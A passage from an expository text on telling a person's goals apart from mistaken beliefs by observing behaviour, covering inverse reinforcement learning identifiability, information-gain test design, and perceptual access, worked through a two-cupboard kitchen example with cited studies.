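There are 40 rewards in all, one for each action in each state, and the count of 30 also assumes that the observer already knows the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. An observer can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the kitchen example, this means assuming that the person enjoys opening left-hand cupboards.

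A reward function that fits the observed behaviour perfectly can still make bad predictions when the environment changes. Suppose an observer's model gives the student 5 extra points whenever he steps towards a certain street corner and deducts 5 when he leaves it. If we ignore discounting, these points cancel out on every route, so the model predicts the same walks as it would without them. But if a barrier then turns back half of those who try to reach the corner, a student who is turned back keeps his 5 points because he never leaves the corner. The model may therefore predict that he will keep walking into the barrier.

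Some predictions hold even when the data leave the rewards uncertain, and an observer who needs only those predictions doesn't have to identify the rewards. Rawat and Rust also mention that experiments can help, because seeing the person act in two environments that work differently enough may let the observer identify the rewards up to a constant.

### Ranking observations before making them

In practice, an observer has a short list of explanations and a limited number of options for what to look at next. They can compare those options in advance by listing the rival pairs of belief and goal, working out how probable each possible observation is under each pair, and then calculating how much each observation should reduce their uncertainty.

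Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, study how an analyst should choose between experiments on a person's utility, and argue that the value of an experiment should depend only on what it may reveal. Expected information gain is one measure that satisfies this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that an observation promises before it is made. The uncertainty itself is

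−Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the probability of each explanation and Σ means that we add up the terms. Two equally likely explanations give 1 bit of uncertainty. The two leading explanations in the kitchen have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 once we set the slips aside, which gives 0.72 bits.

Suppose the observer could watch the same person in a kitchen where the cupboards have glass doors. The person can see what is inside, so their choice depends on their goal. Coffee drinkers and tea drinkers each open the cupboard containing their drink with probability 0.9, so this test identifies the goal correctly 90% of the time.

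If the person chooses coffee (probability 0.74), the probability of the tea explanation falls to 0.03, and 0.18 bits of uncertainty remain. If they choose tea (probability 0.26), it rises to 0.69, and 0.89 bits remain. On average, about 0.36 of the initial 0.72 bits remain, so the expected gain is also about 0.36. If the person chooses tea, the observer becomes less certain than before, going from fairly confident in one explanation to moderately confident in the other, but this is still progress if the first explanation was wrong.

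| What the observer could look for | Probability if coffee, correct belief | Probability if tea, reversed belief | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the left cupboard again before seeing inside | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Takes milk out of the fridge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Chooses coffee when the doors are glass | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| The same, if the person slips half as often | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

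The milk figures are invented, but the small gain is typical of a habit that the two groups nearly share. The observer would need many observations of the milk habit to learn as much as from one choice with glass doors.

The observation in the first row gives 0 bits whatever the observer's prior, and repeating it would not help. If every observation on the list has the same probability under both explanations, the observer needs a different kind of observation.

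Repeating a test does help if the test separates the explanations. Two choices with glass doors give 0.53 bits on average, slightly more than one choice by the more careful person, as long as a slip on one occasion doesn't make a slip on the next more likely.

The list of explanations should include the less likely ones, because an observation may settle one question but not another. For example, if the person chose tea when the cupboards had glass doors, we still wouldn't know whether they had the cupboards mixed up in the original kitchen or just slipped.

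### When the data needed are out of reach

Identification concerns what unlimited data could show, but real observers have limited data. Suppose that people with the reversed belief are slightly less sure of it, and so open the left cupboard 89% of the time instead of 90%. The two explanations are no longer observationally equivalent, so enough repeated choices would separate them. But the observer would need about 8,000 choices on average, or 22 years of daily breakfasts, to move from odds of 4 to 1 against tea to 20 to 1 in favour. If the cupboards had glass doors, seeing the person choose tea twice would be enough. Relying on the difference between 89% and 90% also requires knowing both percentages exactly, because a slightly more careless coffee drinker would open the left cupboard 89% of the time too.

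*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) found a similar gap using simulated choices. In its model, people choose between options by applying a softmax rule to the options' expected utilities, and an analyst uses those choices to infer their beliefs, their utilities and how reliably they pick the best option. The analyst could recover reliability well, but beliefs and utilities remained uncertain because many combinations of the two gave almost the same expected utilities.

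Helzner then added choices between lotteries with stated odds. These choices don't depend on the person's own beliefs, so they provide information only about utility. He proved that a varied enough set of lotteries identifies the utilities, and checked that his own set of 15 met this condition. But when he compared data sets with the same number of choices, including the lotteries reduced the uncertainty about utility by less than 1%.

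A standard check on the software did not reveal this problem. In simulation-based calibration, the analyst picks true values, simulates choices from them, and tests whether the model's estimated ranges contain the true values as often as they should. Helzner's models passed for each quantity taken separately, which is possible because even a very wide range can contain the true value at the stated rate. To tell whether the data have separated beliefs from utilities, the analyst has to check how much the ranges have narrowed from the prior and whether errors in one are still correlated with errors in the other.

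The figure of less than 1% is specific to one design and one set of priors. Helzner didn't choose his lotteries to be as informative as possible about utility, and he leaves that to future work. A better selection might reveal more about utility with the same number of choices.

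## Choosing tasks and situations in which the explanations predict different actions

An observer who can choose the person's task or change its setting doesn't have to wait for an informative action. The observer can watch the person do tasks with a known goal, infer what the person believes, and use that belief to interpret later actions. Or the observer can change the situation so that someone who wants coffee would act differently from someone who wants tea.

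### Learning beliefs from an errand

Suppose a guest asked for tea yesterday. The person reached for the left cupboard to get it, but the guest had to leave before the person had opened it. Today the person opens the left cupboard for themselves.

The observer knows that the person wanted tea yesterday, so yesterday's reach to the left had a probability of 0.9 if the person has the cupboards reversed and 0.1 if the person's belief is correct. Today's action alone favors coffee with a correct belief over tea with a reversed belief by 4 to 1. Including yesterday's reach changes the ratio to 4 × 0.1 against 1 × 0.9, or 4:9. If the person had reached for the right-hand cupboard yesterday, the ratio would be 36:1.

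If we count all four pairs of belief and goal, the probability that the person wants tea today rises from 0.26 to 0.65. The errand isn't evidence of the person's own taste, since the guest wanted the tea. It matters only because it shows what the person believes, which changes how we should interpret today's action.

Reddy and colleagues built their algorithm for learning a person's internal dynamics on the same idea. It has to use the person's choice of actions to infer what they expected, because the outcomes only show how the controls really work. If a player fires a thruster expecting to drift gently and crashes instead, a record of the outcome contains the crash but not the expectation.

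1. Collect the person's actions on several tasks whose rewards the observer knows, such as landing a spacecraft at different sites.
2. Guess the internal dynamics, T, meaning where the person thinks each action leads from each state. The guess has to be the same for every task.
3. For each task, work out what every action would be worth if T were true:

   Q(s, a) = the average, under T, of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

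Here s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. R is the task's known reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The method turns these values into probabilities with the softmax choice rule. It then changes the guess so that the actions the person actually took become more probable, and repeats the process.

In practice, the program adjusts Q and T together to make the observed actions probable. It adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the two sides of the equation in step 3.

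Observing a single task isn't enough to tell what a person believes. If they are always trying to reach the same landing site, any button they press fits the belief that every button takes the craft straight there. In the kitchen, someone who reaches left for tea may have mixed up the tea and coffee cupboards, or may think both contain tea. If they reach right when a guest asks for coffee, it becomes much less likely that they think both contain tea.

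Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the guesses by assuming that whatever the person expects a button to do, one of the buttons really does. This suits a person who has mixed up the controls, like the cook with the wrong hob knob.

### What the simulations and the lander game showed

The first simulated user moved around a grid of 49 squares using four buttons, but had the buttons mixed up. Each square could be the target, which gave up to 49 tasks. The algorithm learned the mix-up more accurately as the number of tasks increased. It did better when the mix-up was the same on every square than when it varied.

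Another simulated user had to steer a moving point to a target. The arrow keys controlled its acceleration, but the user believed that the keys controlled its speed and that releasing a key would stop it. The user therefore kept overshooting. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs from 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets.

These simulated users chose almost perfectly given their beliefs, as the algorithm assumes. The Lunar Lander study tested the algorithm on people, who may not choose so well. The game had nine landing sites, and each of the 12 players made 45 attempts without help and 45 with it. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of the game's physics settings and looked for those under which the players' unassisted actions would have made most sense. The speed of the game mattered far more than the other six settings. Players acted as though the game were slower than it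 was, and its forces therefore weaker, and they often hit the ground.

The assistance program used this result to work out where a player expected the craft to go when they pressed a button, then took the action that would actually send it there. With the assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

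It is less clear that the players had a false belief. Someone who knows exactly how fast the craft falls, but can't react in time, will also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. With assistance, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, so the help would have suited a slow player as well as a mistaken one. The cause hardly matters for assistance, but it matters for diagnosis, because explaining gravity to someone with slow reactions won't help them land.

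Professional sport offers unusually clear goals. In the study of tennis professionals' beliefs about their serves, which Rawat and Rust credit to Anderson and colleagues (2025), the state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the belief is the probability the player assigns to each possible next score after each serve. The researchers give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

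The drawback of fixing the goal is that the observer will interpret any departure from it as an odd belief. If a server who is comfortably ahead saves energy for the next game, the model can explain this only by what the server thinks will win points. The same problem arises in the kitchen errand. Someone who reaches left may be getting their own coffee before the guest's tea, and an observer who rules this out will, without good reason, raise the probability of a reversed belief from 0.20 to 0.69.

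### Whether the belief carries over

The approach depends on the person having the same belief in both tasks. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal dynamics stay fixed, and consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a machine but still find it hard to control. Their lander players fit that description. After playing without help, they rated the statement "I improved over time" 3.08 out of 7 on average, so most didn't feel that they were learning much. The researchers also fitted a model to each player's unassisted games and found that it matched the one they had fitted to earlier players. This suggests that players shared a stable mistake, although a slow reaction time would be just as stable.

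A belief about what is in a cupboard can change in a second. Suppose yesterday's guest had stayed, and the person had opened the left door and seen the coffee. If the person opens the left cupboard today, the probability that they want tea is only 0.10. An observer who assumes that the person still has the cupboards reversed will put it at 0.65.

A task that reveals a person's mistaken belief can also correct it, so the observer has to either record the choice before the person sees the result or model how the person learns from the result.

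Beliefs may also fail to carry over from one place to another, as with the simulated user whose buttons did different things in different squares. A person who has two cupboards reversed at work may know their own kitchen perfectly well. How widely a mistake recurs depends on where it came from. Someone who thinks that people always keep tea above the kettle will make the same mistake in many kitchens, while someone who misremembers one shelf will not. The observer can also leave out one of the known-goal tasks and use the belief inferred from the others to predict what the person does in it. If the prediction fails, the observer has little reason to rely on that inferred belief in a task whose goal is unknown.

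### Changing the situation to find the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups in this field worked out how much an observer can learn about a person's goal by watching them in more than one situation.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated two reasons why behaviour doesn't pin down a reward. The first is that some changes to the rewards, such as doubling them all or adding 10 to each, alter no choice in any situation, so nobody needs to know which version is right. The second is that the agent never faced a choice that would distinguish the possible rewards. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way.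 Moving the walls shows which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

They then proved that an observer who can arrange any situation needs very few. Their method is easier to follow with drinks than with squares. First, the observer offers drinks in pairs and keeps the one chosen from each pair, which finds the favourite among eight drinks in three rounds. The same procedure finds the least favourite. If the favourite is coffee and the least favourite is water, the observer gives coffee a value of 1 and water a value of 0.

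To place tea on this scale, the observer offers a choice between tea for certain and a machine that dispenses coffee half the time and water otherwise. If the person takes the tea, it is worth at least 0.5 to them, and the observer raises the machine's chance of coffee to 75%. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers measure the value of tea to within about a thousandth. The observer can run the search for every drink at the same time, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of drinks and ε the error allowed.

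Few observers have that much freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the observer used only one maze, the estimated value of at least one square was off by more than 5, even in the best of the many versions they tried. As an alternative, they chose each new maze by how many possible reward functions it was sure to rule out, whatever the agent did.

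Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the task's reward instead of the environment. They assume that a person acts on the sum of the task's reward and a private reward that stays the same across tasks. A driver rewarded for parking, for example, may also care about not boxing other cars in. If the observer can set the task reward, they can raise or lower it until the person chooses a different action, just as we could measure how strongly someone prefers coffee by offering them money to take tea. Because the task reward is in known units, the observer also learns the scale of the private reward, and only an added constant remains unknown.

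They also considered an observer who can't choose the tasks. A software agent proposes what to do in each task, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the proposal is worse than their own choice by more than ε. The agent keeps track of the region of reward functions that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre, so each mistake rules out a large part of the region. The agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is now the number of unknown reward values.

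This guarantee covers the agent's mistakes but doesn't ensure that it learns the person's goal. If every task is the same, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never be wrong again, without learning why the person acts that way. Similarly, a household robot that hasn't surprised anyone for a month may not have faced any new situations.

### Why two environments can be enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that under the softmax choice rule two environments will often do. In a single environment, the rewards that fit a person's behaviour are all those of the form

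reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

Here π(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in state s, λ sets how random their choices are, and γ is again the discount. The value of being in each state is v, and the observer can choose any numbers for it and still fit the behaviour perfectly. So the observer can't tell whether the student who kept stepping towards a street corner likes the corner or where it leads.

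The observer can then put him in a second environment, where the corner leads to a different place, and see if he still goes there. The same reward has to fit both environments, each with its own v, so the observer can set the two formulas equal. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. Two discount rates can have the same effect as two environments, since a person who cares less about the future has less reason to go somewhere only for what comes next.

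*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a calculation that the observer can use beforehand to check whether two environments "differ enough". The observer arranges the probabilities of moving between states in a matrix. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix (the number of independent equations it contains) is one less than the number of unknowns. In the example above, the rank has to be 19. If the observer has only estimated the probabilities, the plain calculation can give the wrong answer, because small errors can change the rank.

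They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. If part of the situation changes regardless of what people do, as the weather does, their choices can't show how much they enjoy that part. Carrying an umbrella doesn't show whether someone likes rainy days, because nothing they do can make it rain. Often this doesn't matter, because we can predict people's choices without knowing a preference that doesn't affect any of them.

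| Work | What varies | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Where actions lead | Its scale and an added constant |
| Amin and colleagues | The task's own reward | An added constant |
| Cao and colleagues | Where actions lead, or the discount rate | An added constant, if the two cases differ enough |
| Rolland and colleagues | The same, with two or more people who share a reward | An added constant, if the matrix has the required rank |

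According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that an observer who watches experts plan over different horizons can identify their discount rates as well as their rewards.

### A false belief that goes everywhere

None of the results in the table solves the problem of the two cupboards. In each, the observer knows how every environment works and assumes the person does too, which rules out mistaken beliefs as an explanation before the experiment begins.

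Suppose that tea is worth 0.4 to the person, but they wrongly think the drinks machine dispenses coffee only half as often as it really does. They will reject the machine until its real chance of dispensing coffee reaches 80%, because only then do they think the chance is 40%. The observer's search will therefore settle on 0.8 as the value of tea, and asking more questions would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

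The observer can just as easily get the goal backwards. Suppose a company packs coffee in green jars and tea in brown ones, and a person who wants tea believes it is the other way round. Even if the observer puts the jars in 200 different kitchens, at any distance and behind any obstacle, the person will go to exactly as much trouble for the green jar as a well-informed coffee drinker would. The rank calculation will give the right result, but the observer will wrongly conclude that the person loves coffee.

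A mistake about only some of the environments is easier to catch. Under the theorem that Cao and colleagues proved, either the reward is identified up to a constant or no reward fits both environments. If someone acts like a coffee drinker in the kitchen and a tea drinker in the café, no fixed taste explains both, and the observer has a reason to suspect a false belief (or a change of mind). With 40 equations and 20 unknowns, such a contradiction can easily arise, though it never does in the example of the green and brown jars.

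*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) presents a version of the problem that allows for false beliefs. This version has three unknowns: the agent's reward, the agent's belief about what its actions do, and what those actions really do. The agent's choices depend on the first two, while the results of those choices depend only on the third. The method searches for the combination that makes the recorded choices and results most probable.

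Their experiment didn't test false beliefs, however. A simulated traveller crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image, where a step in the intended direction succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The researchers assumed that the traveller knew these odds, which left two unknowns instead of three and made the traveller's choices evidence about the terrain. Avoiding the forest, for example, suggested that it was hard to cross, even if nobody had been seen trying. With few demonstrations, the method estimated the terrain more accurately than counting the observed steps did. But if the traveller had avoided an easy forest because of a false rumour, the method would have wrongly inferred that the forest was hard to cross.

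Two years later, Reddy and colleagues used the grid and the simulated user with mixed-up buttons to test a variant that let belief and reality differ. The variant had to learn the rewards and the internal dynamics at the same time, and it did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which learned the dynamics first. This is only a simulation, but it supports first finding out what the person believes about each environment, and only then treating their behaviour in it as evidence of what they want.

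### A tin of tea on the counter

The observer can sometimes make the belief irrelevant instead of measuring it. Suppose the person reaches for the left cupboard, but the phone rings before they open it. While they are out of the room, the observer puts a tin clearly labelled "tea" on the counter, nearer than either cupboard.

A person who wants coffee and knows it is in the left cupboard has no use for the tin, and still opens that cupboard with probability 0.9. A person who wants tea and thinks it is in the left cupboard can now get it more easily by taking the tin, and does so with probability 0.9. We assume that each person takes the other of these two actions with probability 0.1.

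The odds of the first explanation against the second were 4:1 when the phone rang. If the person comes back and opens the left cupboard, the odds become 4 × 0.9 to 1 × 0.1, or 36:1. If they take the tin, the odds become 4 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, or 4:9. Either action changes the odds, which no number of earlier reaches for the left cupboard could do.

The tin has to be nearer than the left cupboard, because a person who is sure that the cupboard contains tea has no reason to prefer a tin that is just as far away. The figure of 0.9 is based on the tin saving one unit of effort, and the test becomes weaker as that saving shrinks.

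| Where the tin is, compared with the cupboard | Tea drinker with reversed belief takes the tin | Ratio after "left" | Ratio after "tin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit nearer | 0.9 | 36:1 | 4:9 |
| Equally far | 0.5 | 7.2:1 | 4:5 |
| One unit further | 0.1 | 4:1 | 4:1 |

In the last row, both people open the left cupboard nine times out of ten, and the observer is back where they started.

A useful variation therefore changes what one explanation predicts and leaves the other's prediction alone. It isn't enough for the person's behaviour to change. If the left door jams, fewer people will try it, but this puts off the coffee drinker and the mistaken tea drinker equally. Or suppose that the person watches the observer carry the contents of each cupboard, hidden in a closed box, across to the other. The coffee drinker will now go to the right, and so will the tea drinker, who thinks that the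 tea has moved there. Both predictions have reversed, but they are still the same prediction. (A variation that changes both would work if it sent the two people to different places.)

We can look for such variations by asking what each explanation depends on. The mistaken tea drinker goes left only because they think the left cupboard is the easiest place to get tea. An easier source of tea that they can't be mistaken about would remove this reason without affecting the coffee drinker. Letting the person see into the cupboards would also remove it, by correcting the belief. We can then calculate each variation's expected information gain to decide which is worth the effort.

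Taking the tin is more direct evidence of the goal than of the belief. Once we include all four pairs and the reach before the phone rang, it raises the probability that the person wants tea from 0.26 to 0.76. That 0.76 includes a 0.53 probability that the person wants tea and has the cupboards reversed, and a 0.23 probability that they want tea, know where it is, and first reached left by a slip. Taking the tin can't separate these two cases, because the person would take it in both. The original reach for the left cupboard still favours the mistake over the slip, by 9 to 4.

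The test also relies on assumptions about goals. A person who only slightly prefers coffee might take the tea because it is closer. If such people do this 30% of the time, taking the tin moves the ratio only to 4:3, which still favors coffee. A tea drinker might leave the tin alone because it looks like someone else's, or because they dislike that brand. A person who sees a tin appear on the counter may interpret it as a hint that they should have tea.

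An observer who combines the tin with a known-goal task relies less on either one. Suppose the person reached left for the guest's tea yesterday, reached left again today, and then took the tin. Yesterday's errand is evidence that they have the cupboards reversed, and the tin is evidence that they want tea. The probability that they want tea and have the cupboards reversed rises from the observer's initial 0.10 to 0.90.

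## Establishing what the person could see

In the examples of the guest's errand and the tin of tea, the observer had another action to interpret. Perceptual access, meaning what the person could see or otherwise notice, is useful even before the person acts. Someone who watched a housemate stock the cupboards probably knows where the tea is, whatever they want to drink.

Baker and colleagues treat a belief as an effect of what the person perceives and already thought, and as a cause of what the person does. An observer can therefore infer the belief from perception or from action. Inferring it from action requires an assumption about the person's goal, so a mistaken belief can be confused with a different goal. Inferring it from perception mostly doesn't require that assumption, because what someone can see from a given spot depends far more on walls and other obstacles than on what they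 want.

In the kitchen example, what the person could see changes the prior probability that their belief is reversed. The observer set this probability at 0.2 without knowing what the person had seen. If the person watched the housemate fill the cupboards, 0.02 is more reasonable. When the person opens the left cupboard, the odds that they want coffee and have a correct belief, rather than want tea and have a reversed one, are 0.98 to 0.02, or 49:1.

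Now suppose the tea used to be on the left, and the housemate swapped the contents of the cupboards while the person was out. Someone who remembers the old arrangement would now be wrong about which cupboard holds the tea, so the observer might give that mistaken belief a probability of 0.9. After the same action, the ratio is 1:9. Psychologists have used this kind of unseen change to test children's understanding of false beliefs since Wimmer and Perner's experiments in 1983.

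The two ratios differ only because of what the observer knew beforehand. Good access also makes a slip the main alternative to a different goal. If the person who watched the filling wants tea after all, they are about five times as likely to have opened the left door by a slip as through a mistaken belief.

### Computing a line of sight

In the food-truck studies, Baker and colleagues represented the student's view as an isovist, the region of all points he could see from where he stood. We can find it by drawing straight lines from his position in all directions and stopping each one at the first building it meets. The region changes as he walks, and the far parking spot enters it when he rounds the corner.

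The observer then works out what each possible world would look like from that position. If two worlds would look the same, the person's belief about which of them is real shouldn't change.

Suppose someone is 95% sure that the tea is in the left cupboard, whose door is ajar. They can't see inside from the kitchen doorway, so they remain 95% sure. Two steps further in, they see what looks like a coffee jar. The probability of seeing this is 0.9 if the coffee is on the left and 0.02 if the tea is (somebody might keep tea in an old coffee jar). Under the updating rule, the weight for coffee is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the weight for tea is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so their probability that the tea is on the left falls to 0.019 / (0.045 + 0.019) ≈ 0.30.

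The food-truck model lets the student see in every direction. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018), which simulates a runner crossing a map of Bremen, uses a 45-degree isovist. When the person's view is this narrow, the observer also has to know which way they were facing. Someone standing at the sink while the housemate filled the cupboards behind them may not have seen any of it.

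In the first food-truck experiment, Baker and colleagues explained the student's field of view to participants and shaded the area outside it on the screen, so participants didn't have to work out what the student could see. In a real kitchen, an observer has to judge the person's view from somewhere else in the room, and can easily assume that the person sees whatever the observer sees.

### Giving the person a view and watching

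The observer can also let the person see what is in the cupboards, as with the glass doors. If the person reaches left in the original kitchen and then goes to one with glass doors, a coffee drinker still goes left with probability 0.9. A tea drinker who had mixed up the cupboards now goes left only by a slip, with probability 0.1. Going left a second time therefore moves the odds of coffee drinker to mistaken tea drinker from 4:1 to 36:1, while going right moves them to 4:9.

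The ratios are the same as for the tin of tea because the second choice again depends on the goal. The observer can then ask what someone with that goal must have believed to make the first choice.

Ordinary rooms have many things in plain view, so an observer may not need to install any glass. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home. In one, Emily can see a wine glass on the kitchen table but walks past it and starts opening cabinets. The question is whether she is more likely to want a wine glass or a cupcake, and the right answer is the cupcake, which she hasn't seen yet.

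Walking past a closed container is more ambiguous. Someone who passes the fridge without opening it may think there is no salmon inside, or may not want salmon. Jin and colleagues deal with this by specifying the goal in their question. They ask what Charles thinks is in the fridge if he has been trying to get a salmon. Without that condition, the observer would face the same problem as with the two cupboards.

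### Working out what someone must have seen

Sometimes the observer knows the goal but not what the person saw. Baker and colleagues studied this case in their second experiment. A man looked for lunch among three food carts, which stood in the north, west and east spots of a building with several halls. Participants saw a drawing of his path but not the carts. They knew he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that he would search until he found the best cart that was open. The Colombian cart was always open, but either or both of the others could be closed. With six ways to arrange the carts and four combinations of open and closed, there were 24 possible worlds.

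In one drawing, the man sees the north cart first, walks on until he can see the west one, then goes back to the north one to eat. He can't have found an open Afghani cart in the north, or he would have stayed there. If the west cart had been the Colombian one, he would have gone on to check the east spot for Afghani food. The best explanation is that the Afghani cart was in the west but closed, so he went back for Burmese food in the north. That leaves the Colombian cart in the east, where he never looked.

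The 176 participants mostly gave this answer, and the model's estimates agreed. Across 19 such paths, the full model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for the true-belief model, 0.46 for the model that gave walking no penalty, and 0.61 for the motion heuristic, which had 48 fitted weights. The uncertainty ranges for these three models are too wide to rank them reliably, but all lie below the full model's range.

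A longer path wasn't always more informative. When the man looked north, west and east before returning to the west cart, people were less sure where the carts were, because several combinations of locations and closures would have produced the same path.

Participants in the experiment didn't have to separate a mistake from a different goal, because they already knew what the man liked. That knowledge let them infer what he had seen, just as the guest's request for tea let the observer infer what the person believed.

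### Looking, checking and searching

People also act to see things. If someone makes an effort to look, they were probably uncertain and cared about the answer. We can make this inference more exact by comparing how much effort looking takes with how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Suppose someone who wants tea is 70% sure it is in the left cupboard, and opening the wrong cupboard wastes one unit of effort. If they open the left one without looking, they expect to waste 0.3 units, so a peek through the gap in the door is worth up to 0.3 units to them. A person who is certain gains nothing by peeking. But for someone carrying a heavy tray, a wrong guess might waste three units, and then a peek is worth up to 0.3 units even if they are 90% sure. Looking therefore also confounds how unsure a person is with how much the outcome matters to them, because mild doubt about something important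 and serious doubt about something trivial can justify the same peek.

Young children seem to understand both sides of this trade-off. In *In Pursuit of Knowledge*, Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger (2021) showed four- and five-year-olds a strong puppet, who could lift a box easily, and a weak one, who struggled. In one experiment, both puppets declined to lift a box to see what was underneath. When asked which puppet already knew, 36 of 48 children chose the strong one, who could have looked easily. In another experiment, both puppets lifted the box, and 32 of 48 children said that the weak one "really wanted to know".

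In the first experiment, the experimenter had told the children that one puppet already knew what was in the box. Without that hint, they might have concluded that the strong puppet had no interest in the box. Someone who declines an easy look may also be uninterested, so the refusal is good evidence of knowledge only if the person had a reason to care.

Adults can consider several of these unknowns together. In Aboody and Jara-Ettinger's *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* (2020), 40 participants watched an explorer decide whether to fetch a map before searching an island for treasure, then judged how much the explorer already knew and how useful the explorer expected the map to be. A model that weighed the information against the effort of getting it correlated with their judgements at 0.86. The researchers caution that ignorant people often skip information that takes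 too much effort to get, while people who know the answer often check it when checking is easy.

The way someone searches can also show what they are trying to find out. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed people shaking a closed box to work out either how many objects it contained or what shape they were. Observers watched two silent videos of the same player and judged in which one the player was trying to learn the number and in which the shape. They were right 76.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

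The boxes' different contents might have caused the different movements, so in a later experiment the researchers put the same 20 small cubes in every box. Accuracy fell to 63.7%, still clearly better than guessing. In a harder version of the game, observers could tell what players were trying to learn even when the players got both answers wrong. An observer can therefore learn what someone was unsure about without knowing what they concluded.

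Identifying the purpose is harder when the same movement could serve either one. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) gives the example of someone pressing on a door, who may want to open it or to know if it is locked. Likewise, the person in the kitchen may have opened the left cupboard just to see what was in it. They may then want tea without having a mistaken belief about where it is, an explanation that the original list of four leaves out.

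An observer who arrives after a search may still be able to infer what the searcher knew from the traces left behind. In *The Signature of All Things*, 35 children aged four to six saw pictures of dressers with different drawers left open, and matched them to searchers who had known different things, such as one who knew exactly where the object was and one who had no idea. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, proposed a model in which people make such inferences by reconstructing the actions that would have left the traces. It fitted participants' judgements better than a model based on simple cues.

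### Where the eyes go

An eye tracker can show where in the visible region the person looked. Most published results, however, are about using gaze to predict what the person will do next. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022) reports that a model by Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015, *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*) predicted people's requests from gaze alone with 76% accuracy. In later work, a robot that used gaze this way reached the right object 2.5 seconds sooner than one that waited for the request.

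People can also predict actions from gaze. In *Action Anticipation* (2018), participants with only an actor's gaze as a cue identified the coming action 50% of the time, compared with a chance rate of one in six. In *MoGaze* (2020), a data set of people moving objects around a room, choosing the object nearest the line of gaze was a better predictor of what someone would pick up than models that also used body position. It worked best about half a second before the person picked up the object.

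These results are useful to a robot that has to hand over the right object, but they don't separate a mistaken belief from a different goal in the two-cupboard case. A mistaken tea drinker looks at the left door before opening it, just as a coffee drinker does, so an observer who predicts the reach half a second early still can't tell which of the two they are watching.

Gaze is more useful here as a record of what the person saw. If the door is ajar and the person looks at the coffee label before reaching in, they probably know what is there, so reaching in is evidence of what they want. If they never look at the label, they may still be wrong about what is there, even though the label was in plain view.

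### When a view doesn't settle the belief

An observer who treats access as proof of belief will be too confident. A better method is to list the ways in which access could have failed, estimate the probability of a reversed belief in each case, and average them:

Pr(reversed) = Pr(access worked) × Pr(reversed if it worked) + Pr(access failed) × Pr(reversed if it failed)

The table applies this to the kitchen. The ratio in the last column compares wanting coffee and having a correct belief with wanting tea and having a reversed belief.

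| What the observer knows | Probability of reversed belief | Ratio after "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about access | 0.20 | 4:1 |
| The person watched the filling | 0.02 | 49:1 |
| The same, with a 30% chance that they didn't notice | 0.074 | 12.5:1 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that they have forgotten | 0.116 | 7.6:1 |
| A housemate swapped the contents while the person was out | 0.90 | 1:9 |
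| The same, with an even chance that the housemate told them | 0.46 | 1.2:1 |
| A housemate swapped the contents, and there is an 80% chance that the person watched | 0.196 | 4.1:1 |

#### Seeing without noticing

The person may have been in the room but looking at their phone. If they didn't notice the filling, the observer should return to the original 0.2 probability of a reversed belief. A 30% chance that they didn't notice cuts the odds against a mistake from 49:1 to 12.5:1, because most of the remaining probability of a mistake now comes from cases where they didn't notice.

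The glass doors have the same weakness. If 30% of people who believe the cupboards are reversed don't look through the glass, a tea drinker with that belief goes left with probability 0.34 instead of 0.1, and a second choice of "left" moves the odds only to about 10.6 to 1.

People also tend to notice what they want, so access depends partly on the goal. If a tea drinker had a 10% chance of missing where the tea went and a coffee drinker had a 30% chance, the ratio after the filling would be about 24:1.

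#### Forgetting

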